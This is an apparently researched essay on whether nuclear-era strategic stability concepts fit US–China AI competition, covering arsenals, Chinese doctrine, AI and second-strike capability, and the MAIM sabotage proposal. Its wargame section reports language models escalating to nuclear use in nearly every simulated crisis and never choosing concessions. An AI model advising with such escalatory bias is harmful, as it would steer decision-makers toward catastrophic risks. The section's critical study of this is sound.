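# Does nuclear-era strategic stability thinking fit US–China competition over AI?

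## What strategic stability means, and how Washington and Beijing understand it

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. Nuclear strategists developed the idea during the Cold War, and it has shaped most thinking about arms control since. The United States and China now compete over artificial intelligence (AI) as well as missiles and Taiwan, and scholars of nuclear policy have begun to apply nuclear concepts to AI. Some ask whether AI will upset the nuclear balance. Others ask whether AI programmes could hold one another in check as nuclear forces do, or whether Washington and Beijing could limit AI as Washington and Moscow limited missiles. The answers depend on what the nuclear terms mean and on how far the US–China rivalry resembles the US–Soviet one.

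### Bombers and submarines

Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability means that neither side expects to do better by attacking first during a confrontation. Arms-race stability means that neither side expects to gain enough from a build-up to justify starting one.

If two rivals each kept a hundred nuclear bombers in the open at ten airfields, and one bomb could destroy an airfield, the side that attacked first could destroy all the other's bombers with ten of its own. Both leaders would know this, so in a crisis even a leader who wanted no war would have a reason to attack, because waiting could mean losing the whole force. If the same weapons were on submarines that the enemy could not find, they would survive a first strike and be used to retaliate, so neither side would gain by attacking first. Building more weapons would not help either side, because it still could not target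 the other's submarines.

Real nuclear forces are harder to classify as stabilising or destabilising. *World nuclear forces* (2026), Kristensen and Korda's chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, treats missile submarines as stabilising because they are hard to hit in a surprise attack. But a submarine close to another country's coast can hit targets much faster than a land-based missile can. Missiles in fixed silos share some of the parked bombers' weakness, because leaders who fear losing them may feel pressure to launch early.

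The hidden submarine provides a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. When two rivals both have this capability, they are mutually vulnerable, meaning each can destroy the other's society and neither can prevent it. Even missile defence can be destabilising, because a country that strikes first needs only enough interceptors to stop the few missiles that survive its attack.

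Accounts of Cold War stability usually attribute it to three conditions. The superpowers had rough parity, so neither could expect to win a race and each had something comparable to trade. Each could count the other's forces, by satellite and later through treaty declarations, so neither had to plan against its worst guess. The threat of retaliation was also believable. These conditions were never secure. George Perkovich (2022), in *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability*, notes that some US–Russian agreements were never ratified, that Russia violated others, and that the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences. Counting forces has since become harder too. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and Kristensen and Korda point out that this also ended the supply of official data that the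 two sides had declared under it.

### An unequal pair

Washington and Beijing have never had nuclear parity. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate the US stockpile at about 3,700 warheads in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* and China's at about 620, a sixth as many, in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. The Chinese figure is still roughly three times what the Pentagon estimated in 2020. China has built about 350 new missile silos, and SIPRI estimates that it now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. However, China stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles.

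The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Such forecasts deserve some caution, because in 1984 US defence intelligence projected more than 800 by 1994, several times what China had even in 2020. The Pentagon also used to project 1,500 by 2035, but its recent reports omit that figure. Even 1,500 would be less than half the present US stockpile. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that parity is coming.

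Counting is the harder condition to reproduce, because for decades China considered it dangerous to let others count its weapons. Its arsenal was so small that an attacker who knew the size might have hoped to destroy all of it, so China hid the number to keep attackers unsure. A Chinese arms-control specialist calls this old policy "quantitative ambiguity" in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. The transparency that reassured Moscow and Washington, who had weapons to spare, would have made Beijing more vulnerable. That reasoning ought to weaken as the arsenal grows, but Beijing still publishes no figure.

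The Pentagon believes that China is also changing how it would retaliate, moving towards what Chinese texts call an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would detect an attack and launch before the incoming warheads land. According to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025), the Pentagon's December 2025 report links more than 100 loaded silos to this posture. Erickson (2025), summarising the same report, gives times of 90 seconds to detect an intercontinental missile and three or four minutes to issue an alert. Chinese crews rehearsed something similar in a November 2021 exercise. Controllers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander ordered a launch on the spot instead of an evacuation.

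Kristensen and colleagues doubt that this adds up to a new doctrine. They have seen no widespread loading of the silos in commercial satellite images, and the preparations would also suit a country that wants to disperse and fire quickly in a crisis after absorbing a first strike. They add that the United States and Russia have long kept silo missiles ready to launch on warning and call the practice stabilising. Launching on warning protects the missiles, but it gives leaders only a few minutes to decide and makes them rely on sensors, which is a large part of why people worry about AI in this field.

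Analysts disagree about why China is expanding its nuclear arsenal, and the answer matters for any attempt to slow the build-up. The usual explanation is that Beijing is protecting its second strike against better American missile defences and precision weapons. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, thinks this explains too little. China did not expand its arsenal much after the United States announced its Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, or after it left the missile defence treaty in 2002. Silos are also an expensive way to counter missile defence compared with decoys or manoeuvring warheads. China's own nuclear experts did not foresee the build-up, and when foreign researchers found the silos, state media dismissed them as windmills, when the obvious reply would have been to blame American weapons. Zhao concludes that President Xi Jinping wants a larger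 arsenal mainly for its political weight, to make Washington accept China's rise and live with it peacefully. If so, American restraint on missile defence would do less to slow the build-up than the usual explanation implies.

Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, finds that Washington and Beijing have had no episode comparable to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which frightened Washington and Moscow into serious talks. Unlike in the Cold War, the United States also now has to deter China as well as Russia. An American arsenal large enough to deter both together will look excessive to each of them alone, and Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the superpower model of arms control can be extended to three countries.

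### Should Washington say that it is vulnerable?

The retaliation condition does seem to carry over. Kristensen and colleagues judge that, with launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas, China could retaliate with at least some of its missiles against any adversary. American officials have nonetheless avoided saying that the two countries are mutually vulnerable. Perkovich, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, argues that they should say so.

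Perkovich's definition is more demanding than the usual one. Two countries are mutually vulnerable when neither can physically prevent the other from inflicting damage that outweighs whatever they are fighting over. He gives four reasons for basing policy on mutual vulnerability. First, it already exists, or China can bring it about whenever it chooses, and a policy that denies this invites recklessness. Second, there is little hope of restraining an arms race or calming a crisis unless policy accepts it. Third, admitting it would push the United States and its allies to spend on conventional defences, where the money would do more good. Fourth, admitting it would show other governments that Washington is willing to talk, which would leave Beijing to explain any refusal.

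Critics think the declaration would do harm. Matthew Costlow, whom Perkovich quotes, expects Beijing to take it to mean that the United States will sacrifice its own interests wherever they conflict with China's, and expects allies to be alarmed. Masashi Murano, a Japanese defence analyst, expects China to behave more aggressively below the nuclear level. Strategists call this worry the stability–instability paradox, in which a smaller war can look safe once both sides rule out nuclear war.

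Perkovich replies that Chinese leaders already believe Washington seeks superiority, and would have to be very credulous to change their minds over a sentence. Murano himself expects China to grow more assertive whatever Washington says. This is a good answer to the fear of emboldening Beijing, but it also weakens the case for a declaration, because leaders who discount American words will not find them very reassuring either. The declaration would still be useful as a test of Beijing's intentions and a discipline on American planning. Perkovich also concedes that no declaration can make equal vulnerability deter both sides equally if one cares far more about Taiwan than the other.

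American policy has since moved in the opposite direction. In January 2025 President Trump announced Golden Dome, an expanded air and missile defence for the United States. Guo Xiaobing, a Chinese scholar cited in the Brookings essay, says this is the first time Washington has openly aimed its homeland missile defence at peer or near-peer rivals. Many of his colleagues think the United States is publicly abandoning strategic stability while still inviting China to discuss it.

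### What Beijing means by the phrase

Chinese speakers use "strategic stability" in two senses, which the Brookings essay attributes to a "reductionist" and a "holistic" school. The reductionists are largely technical and military experts, and include the essay's writer. They use the term as Western theorists do, to mean low incentives to launch nuclear attacks or race for arms. They think China and the United States could have an asymmetric stability despite their unequal arsenals, if Washington accepted China's ability to retaliate and stopped trying to blunt it. The holistic school, represented by the scholar Men Honghua, treats nuclear weapons as one factor among many in a stable relationship between states. It has the wider following among academics and diplomats.

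The broad usage also seems closer to how China's decision-makers think. According to Zhao, China's political leaders have never accepted the Western definition. For them, a stable relationship means above all that the United States accepts the legitimacy of Communist Party rule and respects what Beijing calls its core interests. The term causes so much confusion that Zhao writes of "political stability" and "nuclear stability" instead. A Chinese delegate, Meng, used the term broadly in 2026 when he said, as China Daily reported, that defending the postwar international order was essential to the political foundation for strategic stability. Perkovich's fullest definition partly overlaps with this usage, since it includes an American commitment not to subvert the Chinese government and a Chinese commitment not to change the status of Taiwan by force.

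Chinese official texts also use strategic stability to justify China's own policy. China's State Council Information Office, in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), presents the country's nuclear modernisation as a safeguard of global strategic stability and blames threats to that stability on "a certain country" that seeks absolute superiority. The white paper repeats the pledge never to use nuclear weapons first and promises to keep the arsenal at the "minimum level" that national security requires, but China has never defined that level. Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, argued in his *Remarks* at the Conference on Disarmament (2026) that asking China to join arms control talks with Washington and Moscow is neither fair nor realistic because the arsenals are so unequal.

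### What Chinese analysts and officials expect from AI

Chinese experts mostly discuss AI in the narrow, nuclear sense of stability. According to Jingdong Yuan's review, published in May 2026, they worry that AI-assisted surveillance could help the United States find China's mobile launchers and submarines, which conventional or nuclear missiles could then destroy. Better early warning could improve American defences against any surviving missiles. They also worry that AI could shorten the time for decisions and give commanders wrong assessments based on limited, biased or tampered data. Since neither side can see how the other's systems reach their conclusions, a crisis would be harder to interpret. Suspicion alone might drive a race, with each military adopting AI because it assumes that the other is doing so.

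Yuan reports that the same experts are nonetheless generally confident that strategic stability can survive, partly because AI's uses in nuclear forces are still limited and partly because nuclear states harden, hide and duplicate their retaliatory forces. This confidence is slightly at odds with their warnings, and the evidence for it is thin. Yuan found little public information on how far China has put AI into its own nuclear systems. He is describing expert opinion, and if Zhao is right, that expert community did not foresee that China would build its missile silos.

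Chinese officials have been consistent in their public statements on military AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), called on states, "especially major countries", not to seek absolute military advantage through AI or damage "global strategic balance and stability". It also asked that weapons remain under human control. Li Chijiang, a Chinese arms control official, repeated the point about absolute advantage at a 2026 summit on military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Neither China nor the United States signed the summit's declaration.

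In June 2026 Shen addressed the first UN meeting on military AI. He called AI's spread through armed forces irreversible and asked that all relevant weapon systems stay under human control at all times. The summary in Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) does not contain the phrase "strategic stability", but Shen had used it in October 2025, when he told a UN committee that regulating military AI would help preserve strategic stability and prevent an arms race.

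The Brookings writer sees no major obstacle to Beijing and Washington agreeing on human control of nuclear decisions. The ban on "absolute advantage" is vaguer. It resembles the principle behind mutual vulnerability, that no state should try to make itself invulnerable to the others, but Beijing has not said how to measure such an advantage and is itself pursuing military AI hard. Both the 2021 paper and Shen's June statement concern AI in armed forces. Neither treats a national AI programme as something that could itself deter or be deterred.

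### Three separate claims

Writers who join AI to strategic stability make at least three claims, and evidence for one does little for the others.

The most modest claim is that AI alters nuclear stability. Stability still depends on nuclear weapons, their targets and the fear of retaliation, and AI is a new influence on them. Testing this claim means asking whether AI makes nuclear forces easier to find and how it affects the people and systems that command them.

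A bolder claim is that AI programmes can deter one another, with AI taking the place of nuclear weapons. In the best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. The nuclear comparison holds only if there is a counterpart to the second strike, meaning a harm that each side could reliably inflict on the other's programme even if the other moved first.

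Another claim is that governments can limit the AI competition as they limited nuclear arms. This does not require deterrence between AI programmes, but the parties need something they can count and a way to check it. They also need terms that the side that is behind will accept, and China has so far refused to negotiate on nuclear weapons while its arsenal is smaller.

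## Crisis stability: what AI does to nuclear forces and the people who command them

Whether AI upsets the nuclear balance depends mainly on whether it undermines second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology policy at the White House, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment describe three ways one country could deprive another of this capability. It could find and destroy all of the other side's nuclear weapons. It could disable the other side's NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), the sensors, links and procedures that warn leaders and carry their orders. Or it could build missile defences that stop any weapons that survive its attack. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect AI to help with all three, but they doubt that it will make a disarming strike safe to try.

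### Finding, silencing and intercepting

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, and direct underwater drones to investigate. But Winter-Levy argues that watching even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which can't operate for long, and that a defender can confuse them by playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers.

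Submarines have not always been safe, though. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that China's submarines also have to pass known chokepoints, but he thinks monitoring them would need so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

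AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives engineers pictures for training software. If the software narrows down where a launcher might be, an attacker needs fewer warheads to cover the area. But the launcher keeps moving while the report travels to a missile crew and the missile is in flight. The defender can also cheaply hang netting over roads, build dummy vehicles or drive the launchers faster, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

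Winter-Levy thinks AI's most plausible route to disabling NC3 is a cyberattack. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. But an intruder would need lasting access to some of the best-protected networks in the world and could never test its malware on the real target. In a chapter on the same threat in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, proposes isolating nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks and protecting orders with printed tables of random codes. He adds that an attacker could silence a command network only temporarily and would still have to destroy the weapons.

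Missile defence has to pick out real warheads among decoys that cost far less than interceptors. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle in small bombs along drug trafficking routes. He intends his argument to apply even to AI far beyond human ability. A disarming strike has thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse, and he does not see how any machine could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

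### A hundred launchers

A disarming strike is likely to succeed only if the attacker is almost certain to destroy each launcher. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attacker destroys each with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. If the probability for each launcher rises to 0.99, the chance of destroying them all is about 37 per cent. A 90 per cent chance requires a probability of about 0.999 for each launcher. If the defender doubles its force to 200 launchers, the chance of total success at 0.99 falls from 37 per cent to 13 per cent.

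Missile defence helps an attacker more than these figures indicate. Suppose the attacker again has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and its interceptors stop four out of five missiles that the survivors fire. If each launcher carries one single-warhead missile, each warhead now has only a 1 per cent chance of hitting its target. The chance that no warhead gets through rises from 0.6 per cent to 37 per cent.

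All this assumes that the launchers survive or fail independently, but they share a command network. If a cyberattack has a 20 per cent chance of disabling that network for the whole war, then the chance of no retaliation is at least 20 per cent, however many launchers survive. To reduce that risk, the defender needs separate communication links, or standing instructions for crews who lose contact. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister that the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Attackers have shared points of failure too, since a single flaw in the software that distinguishes launchers from dummies could make them miss dozens of launchers at once.

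Some strategists would settle for less than destroying every launcher. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", the idea that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. On that view, raising the attacker's success rate from 0.80 to 0.95 is worthwhile because it cuts the average number of surviving launchers from 20 to 5. Most academic strategists reply that those five would still do intolerable damage. Beijing cannot know which view an American president would take in a crisis, so even partial progress in finding launchers could alarm it.

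### A large lead in AI

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the cost of countering nuclear forces has protected them more than physics has. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. But Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s, if AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, a country with a large lead could build military hardware for a tenth of the present cost. If interceptors cost $100,000 each while the other side's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. The leading country could then afford radar satellites that look for submarine wakes, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, all at once. He also expects more accurate missiles with smaller warheads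 to cut the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders less reluctant to order one.

The tenfold saving is the weak point of Pimpale's argument. He bases it on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 per cent on administration and sales. Even if AI eliminated all of those costs, total costs would still be between a third and a half of today's, so the rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale expects savings there because production includes engineers' work, and because a satellite part that sells for more than $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. But he gives no figure for how much AI could cut production costs.

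Projects of this size would also be easy to see. A rival that watched the satellites go up would have time to add launchers and decoys, although Pimpale fears the rival would spend more on each launcher than the leader spent to defeat it. Winter-Levy worries more about a change nobody can see, such as a sudden improvement in the software that reads images the United States already collects. China might not know that its launchers had become easier to find. If AI improves faster than the other side can adapt, there could be dangerous "windows of vulnerability". He still expects testing, military doctrine and political caution to slow an attacker.

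Edward Geist, who co-wrote RAND's 2018 study of AI and the risk of nuclear war, went further in a 2023 book that Fearon draws on. Geist argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be impossible for any computer, because the defender can keep adding decoys.

Together, these arguments make a confident disarming strike look unlikely unless one side gains a very large and sudden lead. But in a crisis, a country that fears for its launchers may scatter them, drive them faster, use the radio less or let junior commanders fire without orders from above. These measures protect its second strike, but they also make accidents more likely. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is improbable and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to shoot.

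### When a conventional attack looks nuclear

Nuclear and non-nuclear forces often share satellites, radio links, bases and even missiles, an overlap strategists call entanglement. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, explained in a 2018 article how it could start a nuclear war that neither side wanted. In a war over Taiwan, for example, the United States might bomb a Chinese command post to stop conventional missiles from hitting American bases. If the post also passed orders to nuclear units, Beijing might conclude that a nuclear first strike was coming and that it had to use its nuclear weapons soon or lose them.

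In a 2021 Carnegie working paper, American and Chinese scholars examined the same danger in cyber operations against command networks, where an intrusion meant for spying can look like preparation for an attack.

AI could make these mistakes more likely. Software that searches for conventional missiles may lead an attacker to nuclear ones, particularly where both kinds use the same vehicle, as with China's DF-26. AI is also spreading through networks that nobody thinks of as nuclear. Shanahan (2025), a retired US general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that a huge number of ordinary military networks feed, or could feed, into the nuclear ones. He thinks some other nuclear states separate their nuclear and ordinary networks even less. Horowitz is generally sceptical that a fast conventional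 defeat would lead to nuclear use, since war plans already allow for defeat, but he makes an exception for shared command systems.

### Warning at machine speed

Some writers fear a "flash war", named after the stock market flash crashes that trading programs can cause, in which automated systems respond to each other faster than people can intervene. A nuclear war that starts this way looks unlikely. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 or its formal nuclear decision procedures. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a review of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

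Accounts differ on how much priority militaries now give to nuclear uses of AI. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to nuclear command and control. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The one nuclear use they mention is cybersecurity for NC3. Better cybersecurity might well make a crisis more stable, because a leader who trusts the command network has less reason to fire early.

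In a more plausible version of the flash war, people stay in charge but have less time to decide. Horowitz describes how a government that expects to lose a conventional war at machine speed might decide in advance to launch on warning, or to let commanders fire without further orders. The Pentagon believes China is already moving towards launching on warning, though Kristensen and colleagues doubt it.

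AI Frontiers puts the traditional time for a nuclear decision at 15 to 30 minutes and argues that hypersonic gliders, which use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, cut it to under 10 minutes. This probably overstates the loss for a country with infrared satellites, which would still detect the launch, though the country would know less about where the weapon was going. Much of the problem also comes from the missile itself and would exist without AI.

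Horowitz argues that AI could also give leaders more time to consider whether a warning is real, by recognising a launch sooner. But officers might trust the software when it is wrong. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead. An officer with a much better machine might have believed it. Engineers have to train such a machine on simulated nuclear attacks because they can't train it on real ones.

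Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when their other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. He expects this overconfidence to be most dangerous when a technology is new. Later, officers may instead distrust a system that has become reliable, and ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm.

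Horowitz also expects states to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear strike. The danger is therefore greatest where a country already doubts that its forces would survive. American efforts to track China's launchers could push Beijing towards the kind of automation Washington least wants. This is still a theory. RAND in 2018 and SIPRI in 2019 and 2020 published studies of AI and nuclear risk, but when Horowitz reviewed the field in 2026, he found that AI's use in nuclear forces was still too new for an empirical answer.

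### Language models in simulated crises

With no real cases to study, researchers have tested AI in simulated crises. For *AI Arms and Influence*, a study at King's College London, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast their opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other side's choices. The signal and the action did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

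Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. A model threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent of games. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

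Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent with a deadline. Payne says he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios, because each deadline was tied to a particular scenario.

The games also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen, and this happened 46 times. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents only ever made things worse. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war. Payne reports this himself, but his totals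 for what each model did include the accidents.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object more broadly that wargames exist to study human judgment, so a game between language models yields data only about language models. The two are not surprised that the models escalated. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. The material that models learn from therefore contains much more about standing firm than about accepting defeat. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, also finds that the King's games offer only "limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics".

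Given these objections, the 95 per cent figure can't be read as a forecast of nuclear war. The objections are less reassuring for anyone who plans to use language models as advisers, because a model's habits can affect its advice. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne accepts that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos but points out that models already help strategists make decisions.

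Payne's games had no human players for comparison. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues did, and Payne reports that it found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The deadline result is the most useful part of Payne's study, despite its flaw, because a model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline may give different advice when time is short, as it would be in a real crisis.

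### What Biden and Xi agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed, in a non-binding statement, that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call it "a valuable first step", while AI Frontiers argues that it was easy to make because neither leader would have handed over that decision. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi himself, can authorize a launch. Because the agreement required both sides to give up so little, it is weak evidence that they would agree to limit military AI systems they want.

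The statement covers the decision to launch, but not the warning that prompts the decision, the software that selects targets, or the analysis of what the enemy is doing. A president could personally order a launch because of a false alarm from an AI system, and the order would be consistent with what the two leaders agreed. On paper, US policy goes further than the joint statement by also covering how the president is informed. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, as Horowitz notes.

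Shanahan thinks the larger risk lies here. An analyst might use a language model to summarise intelligence for an ordinary purpose, and the summary might later be used in nuclear planning without a label, so the people choosing between nuclear options would not know that AI had shaped what they were reading. He wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear planning. Agreeing on such a rule with Beijing would be much harder, since neither government can see how the other prepares its intelligence.

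The nuclear powers also have not settled what human control means in practice. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that they had not agreed on definitions, had no way to hold one another to the principle, and had not held sustained talks on how each would apply it.

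## Deterrence between AI programmes: the sabotage proposal and its premises

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed standoff in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI programmes. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

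MAIM rests on four premises. The first is that sole control of superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate its rivals whatever they did in response. The second is that rivals could detect an attempt to gain such control, and the third is that they could sabotage it before it succeeded. The fourth is that a state that knew all this would hold back.

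The sabotage would escalate from covert interference with a model's training to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The other side could back down at any step. Hendrycks and colleagues think states will behave roughly like this anyway. They want governments to make the standoff safer by discussing what would provoke an attack, accepting inspections and building data centres far from cities. They also want governments to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals would find alarming.

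The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, under which a nuclear power holds back because its victim could still retaliate. Under MAIM, the rival instead attacks first, before the dangerous project succeeds. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, Mazarr says this inverts the logic of the Cold War, which depended on neither side being able to launch a first strike.

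Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM relies on preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They use this to answer *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, in which Wildeford and Delaney tested MAIM against seven conditions for nuclear deterrence. Two of their objections were that a victim might be unable to retaliate and might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter a state whoever the saboteur is. This is true of a single attack, but MAIM's escalating steps are meant as warnings, and a state can't respond to a warning if it doesn't know who sent it. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both have them. And MAIM works against crisis stability, because it requires a state to attack first whenever it thinks a rival is about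 to win.

### Would the lead be decisive?

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues object that such a project would provoke China into countermeasures. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing is also a reason not to. If superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, the side that is behind has a motive to start a war before the other gets there, and both sides will be tempted to neglect the risk of losing control of the AI. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer restraint if it could be sure the other would also hold back. The argument works well against people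 who want to race because they think the winner takes everything, but less well against those who just think a lead would be useful.

In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States, and thought it could very likely steal American models if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short delay could become a large gap. They expect this to happen through intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked of doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. Stealing the models might not close the gap because, as Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China has less computing power to run them on.

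But five years of research does not necessarily produce five years of new weapons. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable. Mazarr expects AI to advance unevenly, with years between a scientific discovery and a tested, manufactured product. Nuclear weapons also limit the advantage. Delaney thinks even an attack with speculative AI weapons might leave dozens of warheads available for retaliation. The economic effects are just as unsettled. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* sets out one view in which rivals erode an early lead through imitation and another in which the leader makes it permanent. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of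 the "hype" about AI among technologists.

A decisive advantage therefore looks possible but far from assured. Deterrence, though, depends more on what Beijing believes than on whether it is right. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He also notes that more influential people in China than in America doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley.

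Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones, and point out that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI or prepare cyberattacks against it. That is a good reason to expect spying, but a government would have to be much more certain before it bombed a data centre. In exercises described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, how seriously participants considered destabilising options depended on their view of the first-mover advantage.

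### Seeing a bid for dominance

Rivals would also have to recognise a bid for dominance in time. Jason Ross Arnold raises four difficulties in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Governments can track chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model which cost considerably less to develop than its American counterparts. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report it and leaders to respond. Rivals would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that develop frontier models, some at several sites. Spying can also raise tensions, because information about a rival's progress could help the spy's own country get there first.

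AI capabilities can stay hidden. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms. Beijing could not have learned what these models could do by counting chips. But because two companies made such discoveries independently, a new capability may not stay with one developer for long.

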